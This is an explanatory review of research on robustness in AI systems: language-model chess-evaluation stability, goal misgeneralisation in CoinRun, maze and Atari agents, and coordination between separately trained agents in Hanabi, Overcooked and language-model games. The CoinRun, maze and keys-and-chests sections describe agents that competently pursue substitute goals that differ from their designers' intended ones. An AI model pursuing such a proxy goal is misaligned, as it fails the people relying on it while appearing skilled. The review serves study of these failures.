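Language models usually receive a chess position as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row. Rotating the board changes most of that text, even when the position's value stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used such equivalent positions to measure stability separately from accuracy. Accuracy is how close a model's evaluations are to Stockfish's, and stability is how close its evaluations of equivalent positions are to each other.

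The researchers tested six models from 2025 on sets of 500 items. Besides rotating pawnless boards, they swapped the colours, mirrored the board left to right and described positions in ordinary language instead of the usual notation. They also compared positions one move apart, checking whether a model's evaluation changed by about as much as Stockfish's. They counted two evaluations as inconsistent if they differed by more than 300 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), about the value of a knight or bishop.

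The first version of the paper, from December 2025, compared average differences on rotated boards, which were 627 centipawns for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2,531 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It concluded that GPT-5.1 was accurate but unusually unstable. A revised version shows that this comparison was misleading, because all six models failed on rotation. The best gave consistent evaluations for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

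The averages did not show this because they covered only pairs in which the model gave two usable numbers. The six models returned no evaluation for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, mostly because they wrongly declared them illegal. Before rotation, they returned no evaluation for 355 of the same positions. A model that misreads the board in this way fails before it can judge who is winning.

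On the other four tests, the models ranked almost the same by stability as by accuracy. GPT-5.1 was the most stable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, but the other four models came in the same order on both measures. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to which models would be more stable on these tests, but it did not predict the failure on rotated boards.

Even the better models were often inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the colours, mirrored the board or changed the notation, the share of paired answers that differed by more than 300 centipawns ranged from 13.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 40.9% (xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast). These shares exclude answers that claimed a forced checkmate, which may make Claude look more consistent than it was. Claude claimed one in 422 of its 2,695 numerical answers on the colour-swap, rotation and mirror sets, where Stockfish found none. GPT-5.1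 did so in 10 of 2,822.

The researchers asked about each position only once, so they could not measure how much a model's answers vary when the same position is repeated. Some of the smaller differences may come from this variation. The rotated boards were also unusual because they came from random play with the pawns removed. In 223 of the 500 pairs, rotation removed a castling right, so the two positions were only approximately equal in value. None of these problems seems large enough to explain why nearly all the rotated pairs failed.

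Five of the six models answered without writing out any reasoning first, so the results may not hold for models that do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason first, and its answers were still inconsistent on 39.6% of pairs in the colour, mirror and notation tests. But it differs from the others in many ways, so only comparing the same model with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning helps.

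Hu and colleagues also included positions that break the rules of chess, such as boards with a missing king. Gemini rejected 96.0% of them, and DeepSeek Chat rejected 44.2%. A high rejection rate does not by itself show that a model can tell legal positions from illegal ones, since a model that rejected every position would score 100%.

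## CoinRun and Atari: the same strategy in altered levels

Researchers can alter a video game level and watch what a trained agent does there. Sometimes the agent plays as skilfully as before but heads for the wrong place. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in new conditions.

### Moving the coin

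In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Taking the coin ends the level and gives the only reward, which is 10. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and let the agents play without further training. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right end. Agents from several training runs all did this.

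Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It took the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin often lies on the way to the right end, so an agent can take it by accident. To estimate how often this would happen, the researchers wrote a simple program that only moves right, sometimes jumping. This program took the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage could come from dying or getting stuck less often. The success rate also doesn't show how the agent behaved when it missed the coin. In one recorded level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

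When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced misses further. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the right end missed it a little less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

### Two goals with the same training score

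Let R be the intended reward, for taking the coin, and R′ an imagined reward for reaching the right end. In the training levels, an agent earns one exactly when it earns the other. Training adjusts the agent only through the reward, so it cannot favour the first goal over the second. Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in these terms. Write π for the trained policy, and π^R and π^R′ for the best policies under each reward. Then

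in the training levels: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

in the altered levels: π ≈ π^R′, but π differs from π^R.

Neither a higher training score nor more training on the same kind of level would show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or to run right. Which rule it learns depends on which is easier for the network to pick up, and an agent can learn to run right without recognising a small coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitute goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that bring reward more often.

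Different parts of one agent can learn different rules. These agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Someone relying on the critic's estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

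### Mazes, keys and chests

The same team trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region in steps. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

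In CoinRun, by contrast, a few unusual levels were enough to make a big difference. The kind of variety probably matters more than the amount. A coin in the middle of a level clearly separates the two goals, whereas a mouse heading for the corner will often come across cheese placed nearby.

In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. The training reward does not make either choice wrong, and going to the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

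In these tests, the substitute goal matched the intended one perfectly during training, but a game with keys and chests shows that agents can learn a substitute goal without a perfect match. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

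### Three outcomes of a changed level

In an altered level, the agent may still succeed. It may fail incompetently, for instance by getting stuck. Or it may competently pursue something else. A low score does not distinguish incompetence from the pursuit of another goal, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test based on the agent's path, τ. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over the possible goals.
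- p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes, averaged over the possible rules.

The agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The test put the probability that a path was goal-directed at over 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and at 6.7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. But these paths were generated by simple rules, not a trained agent, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. So in CoinRun, researchers judge that the agent "wants" to go right from watching it play.

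All three kinds of agent can have a perfect training score, so nobody could have used the score to predict which outcome would occur. Knowing the training levels helps more, because anyone who knew that the coin always lay at the right end could have worked out that running right would earn the same reward. People did foresee failures like this. Barnett suggested the game with keys and chests in 2019, and Hubinger suggested the maze with cheese in 2020. If the training levels had been few and similar, someone who knew this could have expected incompetent failure instead, because agents trained that way tend to memorise sequences of actions.

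When several goals fit the training levels equally well, those levels do not show which one the agent has learned. For example, they did not show that the maze agent would follow colour over shape. Predicting that requires knowing what such networks learn most easily, or testing the agent on a few altered levels. After such a test, the behaviour is easy to predict, since the CoinRun agent runs right wherever the coin is. In Yudkowsky's example of the drive to the airport, misjudging the agent's goal would be like trusting the driver's skill and knowledge of the city but being wrong about the destination.

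### Changing Atari games through the console's memory

Researchers have tested more game-playing agents on Atari games than on any other collection, usually on the same version of each game that the agents trained on. The games' source code is not public, so researchers can't edit the rules directly. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, instead alter the games by overwriting the simulated console's memory while a game is running.

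HackAtari first identifies which memory cell holds which property of the game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 50 has no effect, because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing cell 21 moves the paddle. HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and had grown to more than 220 variations by 2025.

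If an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty may be the reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on changes that should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. If an agent's score collapses in an easier game, the agent must have depended on something the change removed.

### The shortcut in Pong

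In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. The game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the two are usually close, and an agent can tell roughly how high the ball is by looking at the opponent's paddle.

This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a pattern in its training that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers often examine agents with maps that show which parts of the screen influence an agent's choices. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly, but they do not show how the agent uses each object.

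HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version breaks the connection because the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, scored 18 in the original game, where it won almost every point, and −15 in this version, where it lost most of them. Random play scores about −21.

Delfosse and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation. The score is consistent either with an agent that competently follows the opponent's paddle or with one that can no longer find the ball and is simply incompetent.

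### How large the drops are

Blüml and colleagues compared six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. DQN, an early method for playing Atari from the screen image, learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. C51, MDQN and i-DQN refine DQN, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the action probabilities directly. All the agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames.

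The researchers measured each change relative to random play, whose score may also differ between versions. If M is the agent's score and R the random score in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the scores in the altered game, the relative change is

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

For PPO in Pong, this is (5.6 − 38.6)/38.6, a loss of about 85%.

The table shows scores before and after some of the changes. For the agents, each score is the average of the middle half of their games, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad ones. The last column shows scores for people who had just learned the game.

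| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks do not move | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
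| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every algorithm did significantly worse over the full set of variations. IMPALA did best and still scored above expert human level on average, but it lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

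Scores in the original game were a poor guide to which agent would do better in altered versions. In the original Freeway, PPO scored 31 and IMPALA scored 33. With the cars stopped, PPO fell to 8 while IMPALA kept its score. In a related version that stops the cars at the edge, the ranking reversed, with PPO scoring 39 and IMPALA 11.

### How much one agent's score varies anyway

Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between plays of the same game. Clary, Foley and colleagues measured this variation in five Atari games in *Let's Play Again* (2019). They used each of three algorithms to train ten agents per game, then had each agent play its game 100 times.

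In Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. Their mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. The small standard error shows only that the mean is precise. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score is about 100 points. In Q*bert, the scores of agents trained with an algorithm called A2C formed two clusters. Their mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores, so a forecaster who predicted it would rarely have been close. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the ten agents' scores, which points to differences between training runs.

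At the time, researchers often reported only an average, or even a single score, for each trained agent. Clary and colleagues recommended publishing the whole distribution. Blüml and colleagues give 95% intervals, which help separate real drops from chance. PPO's interval in Pong was 14 to 19 before the change and −17 to −13 after it, so that drop is real. Its intervals in Space Invaders overlap, so the small decline there could be chance.

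### What the comparison with people shows

Blüml and colleagues also tested 128 people, each on one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, participants played the original for 15 minutes and then the altered version for another 15. The average score rose in 13 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that chase the player constantly, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

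These results support the claim that most of the changes make the games easier, at least for people. In Freeway and Kangaroo, people's scores at least doubled. But the participants always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They were also beginners, often with little skill for the changes to disrupt. In the original version of Boxing, they averaged −3, which is below the 1.5 scored by random play, so their results cannot show whether a new colour would lower a skilled player's score.

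The paper's title therefore claims more than the comparison supports. In Pong, the scores of five of the six algorithms fell from far above the beginners' scores to roughly the same level or slightly below, while IMPALA's stayed far above. In Space Invaders with moved shields, all the agents still scored higher than people. The evidence for large drops is strong, but a fair comparison of how well agents and people adapt would need people whose starting scores are similar to the agents'.

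### The objection that nobody trained the agents for this

Neither the agents nor the people had practised the altered games, but the people had two advantages. They could learn during their 15 minutes, while the agents' policies were fixed, and they knew from everyday life that stopped cars are less dangerous than moving ones.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the altered games. In Pong with the lazy opponent, such an agent scored 18.1, compared with −12.6 for one trained on the original. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, the corresponding scores were 2,228 and 456. PPO can therefore learn these versions, but agents trained on the original games gained nothing from learning a rule that would also work in the altered ones.

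In Kangaroo without enemies, however, even agents trained on the altered version scored 0. In the original, an agent can collect points by punching monkeys. Without them, it has to find other sources of points, such as reaching the baby kangaroo at the top. The agents never learned to do this, because they never came across the reward for it. A score of 0 in that version is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, since the remaining reward may just be hard to find.

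The objection is a good reason not to conclude that the algorithms cannot learn the right rule. It matters less for predicting what a particular trained agent will do, because that agent may encounter changed conditions without retraining.

### Remedies

Varying the training levels is the most direct remedy, and it worked in CoinRun even when only 2% of levels were unusual. But if the unusual levels are too rare, the agent may not learn to handle them. For example, if the coin is somewhere other than its usual place in one level in 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1% of its average reward.

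*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that instead minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own. In the example, the agent's regret in the unusual level is 10 points, however rare the level is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In experiments with small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

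Varied training also requires someone to think of the right variations. *JAXtari* (2026), a suite of Atari games designed to be easy to modify, offers ten changes to Pong, including an opponent that moves at random. An agent trained against this opponent cannot use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

Another approach uses object-based agents, which receive the positions and types of the objects on the screen, or an image with the background removed, instead of the raw image. In experiments by Blüml and colleagues, this largely solved the problems with colour. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, PPO scored 4 with the raw image and 256 with a simple mask of the objects, almost the same as the masked agent's score in the original game. Two kinds of masked agent also scored 12 in Pong with the lazy opponent, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO. The reason is unclear, since they could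 still see the opponent's paddle.

Object-based agents had more trouble when the rules of play changed. The masked agents scored 0 in Freeway with stopped cars. SCoBots, the best object-based design, uses decision trees to choose its actions. It lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in 13 Atari games and tests them on HackAtari variations.

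Armstrong and colleagues instead had the agent explore 50 altered CoinRun levels without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and proposed two possible goals. A person chose the right one from example images, and the agent then trained on altered levels using that goal. It took the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both goals, with no person choosing between them, took it in 65.42%. These are clear improvements, but the algorithm is proprietary, some of the authors work for the company behind it, and the method needs access to the altered levels in advance.

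An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the right end of each level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and could let the expert choose its next action. In one set of methods, it asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed it was unsure.

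Asking helped, but the agent usually asked too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, about as well as methods that looked for unusual features in what the agent saw.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two helper programs directly on the altered levels to decide when to ask. Both did much better than every other method. The helper that received the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It mostly asked near ledges.

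Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent's uncertainty cannot be used to detect that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect, because the ledges may have been easier for the helper to use even if the network contained some trace of the coin. The agents in the original CoinRun experiments missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that such a trace may exist.

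## Hanabi and Overcooked: strategies from separate training runs

In CoinRun, agents from several training runs all learned to run right. But many games have several equally good ways to play, and chance events early in training can decide which one an agent learns. This need not affect results in a two-player zero-sum game such as two-player poker, because different optimal strategies guarantee the same minimum average result. In a cooperative game, two agents can each play very well with their own training partner but fail when paired with each other.

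### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack for each colour in ascending order and earns a point for each card added, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order.

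In Hanabi, a hint can convey more than its literal content if both players know a convention, such as "a hint about your newest card means you should play it". Agents that train together develop conventions by trial and error, and nothing in the training makes those conventions understandable to anyone else. In an example from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), one agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. Another agent, trained separately by the same method, took that hint as an instruction to play the second card.

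The paper calls the problem zero-shot coordination. Agents that trained separately must work together the first time they meet. Their designers may agree on a training method in advance, but not on a strategy.

### Two scores for one method

To find out whether a method produces compatible agents, researchers run it several times with different seeds and pair the resulting agents. Let J(π_a, π_b) be the average score when agent a takes the first seat and agent b the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two agents as the average over both seatings:

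XP(a, b) = ½ [ J(π_a, π_b) + J(π_b, π_a) ].

If a method is trained S times, its self-play score is the average of J(π_a, π_a) over the S agents, each playing with its own training partner. Its cross-play score is the average of XP(a, b) over all S(S − 1)/2 pairs of different agents. If the cross-play score is much lower than the self-play score, the agents depend on habits that only their own partners share.

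Suppose a game has two incompatible conventions, each run learns one of them with probability ½, and a pair scores 1 if its conventions match and 0 if they don't. Every agent scores 1 with its own partner, so the self-play score is 1. Two agents from different runs match half the time, so the expected cross-play score is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

No pair scores 0.5, however, because each pair either always succeeds or always fails. Wolski and colleagues observed this clustering in practice and recommend training with enough seeds to see all the clusters.

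### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine look alike, so two strangers who both aim for 1 point will match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If they both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time. Ordinary self-play never learns to do this, because an agent that trains with its own partner can settle on one of the nine levers and score the full point.

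Other-Play changes what training rewards. Let φ be a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. For an agent with policies π¹ and π² for the two seats, ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. An agent that always chooses the third lever now meets partners that choose any of the nine with equal probability, so it earns 0.11. The odd lever stays the same under every relabelling and still earns 0.9.

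In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The numbers are not interchangeable, because cards must be played in ascending order. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, which changes from game to game. If one agent uses "blue" to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see that hint as "red" or "green", so the convention no longer works.

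Other-Play removes only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is just as arbitrary, but the method doesn't remove it because it is the same for all colours. Someone also has to list the relabellings beforehand, which is easy for levers and card colours but may be hard elsewhere.

### Results with other agents and with people

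The researchers added Other-Play to SAD, the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time. They also tested an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each combination, they trained 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play without the worst agent |
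|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so you can't tell from them that ordinary SAD agents lose nearly all their points with a partner from another run. The extra task helped even more than Other-Play did, though it has nothing to do with relabelling. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Among agents trained with Other-Play, those with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other runs, and larger networks led to more varied strategies.

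To test the agents with people, the researchers recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so that lucky decks would not favour either agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, which would be unlikely if the agents were equally good partners (p = 0.004).

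The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. That is only slightly below the average for the method behind the Other-Play agent, yet the self-play agent scored over six points lower than the Other-Play agent when playing with people. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easy first check, because a method is unlikely to work with strangers if agents from its own separate runs play badly together. This is sensible, but their results also show that a high cross-play score does not guarantee success with people. The two agents came from different training setups, so the relabelling may not explain the whole difference in their scores with people.

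### When the code differs as well as the seed

If two companies agreed to use Other-Play, each would write its own program, so their agents would differ in more than their random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They wrote 22 variants of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network, the learning rate schedule and how the network's initial weights are chosen. With each variant, they trained eight agents to play Yokai, a cooperative card game that researchers recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for such tests.

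Agents from different runs of the same variant averaged 4.89 points when playing together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different variants averaged 4.85 (95% interval 4.75 to 4.94). Changing the details of the code therefore made no measurable difference beyond that of changing the seed, which supports the usual practice of varying only the seed.

The researchers first discarded 11 of the 22 variants because their agents averaged below 5 points even with their own partners. This is reasonable, since a developer would notice such a failure before releasing an agent, but it means the result applies only to variants that learned the game well. One team also wrote all the variants, and separate companies might interpret the method itself differently, for example by listing different relabellings. The experiment covered one game, one cooperative training method and one underlying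 learning algorithm, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for others.

### Overcooked with human partners

Overcooked is a cooking video game that researchers have simplified into a small grid. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both cooks see everything and share the points. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

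Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used the game to test why self-play agents beat human experts at Go and Dota 2 without having trained with humans. Their explanation is that a competitive agent only gains when its opponent plays worse than expected. They illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent chooses an option that guarantees it 3 points, the human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent chooses an option worth 8 points if the human does the right thing, the human makes a mistake, and both get 1. (Adversarial policies against KataGo show that even in competition a weak opponent can be dangerous, but such opponents are not trying to imitate people.)

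The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts. They trained a simple network on half of the recordings to imitate human play, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play with this network. They compared this agent with one that trained with itself and one that trained in a population of other agents.

Sixty people recruited online each played with one of the three agents in all five layouts. The agent that had trained with the human imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It outscored both in three layouts and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some layouts, a person playing with this agent outscored two people playing together.

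The self-play agents were rigid in ways that an observer could learn to predict. In one layout, the agent used only the upper of two pots. When its human partner filled the lower pot, the agent kept waiting for soup from the upper one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such agents usually played as if everyone would walk in one direction for a given part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a cramped kitchen, an agent kept trying to take one route to the delivery counter even when a person was blocking it. People figured this out and moved aside. The researchers think self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones because only the real people could adapt.

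### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation for their results. The human imitation behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent that trained with it may have seen a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but six years later Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that the range of situations seen in training explains much of the difficulty.

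They distinguish the two causes with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light two bulbs, an even-numbered one for one animal and an odd-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. He can always be right by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players need no convention about which button to press. Yet self-play agents failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice was right with every partner.

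To test the same idea in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten self-play agents in each layout and another ten that started their practice games from varied situations. They collected these situations by periodically having all pairs of agents play together during training and saving every tenth situation. Each agent still learned only by playing with itself. The table shows the average points per game.

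| Layout | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: other runs | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, separately trained agents worked together almost perfectly from the start. In the other three, the varied starts helped a great deal, although the agents had no opportunity to agree on conventions. The paper concludes that the original Overcooked mainly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to about 8. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remained, so incompatible habits may still matter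 there. The method is better suited to finding the cause of the gap than to preparing agents for unfamiliar partners, because the saved situations came from games with the agents later used as test partners.

In OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, seeing more situations in training isn't enough for agents to work well with partners from other runs. The recipe changes, often only one cook can see it, and delivering the wrong dish loses points. In one kitchen, that cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with agents from other runs. Training from varied starts raised the score with agents from other runs only to −17. Other-Play, which here relabelled the ingredients, raised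 it to 4 but lowered the self-play score to 122.

The best cross-play score in that kitchen was 46 points, far below the 154 that agents earned with familiar partners. It came from fictitious co-play, which first trains a group of self-play agents, then trains a new agent to partner with all of them and with their earlier, less skilled versions. Other kitchens have no button, and the cooks learn whether a delivery was right only after making it. Strangers have to work out a convention during the game, and no method averaged more than 23 points in cross-play in these kitchens.

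### Choosing better training partners

Recent studies try to give agents a wider variety of training partners. One way is to search for partners with which the agent does badly, but a program that searches for low scores will simply find partners that refuse to cooperate. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, avoid this with a method called GOAT. They train a network on recordings of cooperative play, so that it can simulate many different partners, and then stop changing it. A second program searches among the partners that this network can produce for the one with the largest regret:

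regret = V(P, P) − V(P, C).

V(P, P) is the score the simulated partner P gets with a copy of itself, and V(P, C) is its score with the agent C in training. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with either, so its regret is zero and the search does not favor it. When the researchers replaced regret with a simple search for low scores, the search found partners that stood in a corner, and the agent learned less.

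Forty people each played six rounds, with a different kind of agent in each round. In a new layout with two possible soups, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that both were close to the best possible score there, but GOAT's advantage may also depend on the layout.

Most of this work trains and tests agents in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchen and the partner. They trained a group of self-play agents on randomly generated layouts, then used them as partners to train a new agent, also on randomly generated layouts. The new agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires anticipating the partner's move.

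The researchers tested the agent with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It had never trained on either layout, while four of the five methods they compared it with had trained specifically for them. It still earned significantly more than any of the five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores. The study did not compare it with GOAT.

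### Language models that have no agreed convention

In nine small games, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models coordinate with one another.

In one of these, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off for Bob, who must guess the animal. A right guess earns both players 10 points, and a wrong guess loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, or end the game for 1 point. Two conventions would earn 10 points, "light on means cat" and "light on means dog". If the players have not agreed on one and Bob is equally likely to follow either, signalling earns an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 points. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so it is the best choice with a stranger.

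The researchers told the models that they would play with unfamiliar partners, but many still signalled. Google's Gemini 3 Pro noted in its written reasoning that neither convention was inherently better, but it consistently used "light on" for the cat and did well with copies of itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided that "light on" naturally meant a dog. Other models turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so the signal contained no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

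Playing with a copy of the same model did not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was identical to itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It now always turned the light on, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games when playing with copies of themselves.

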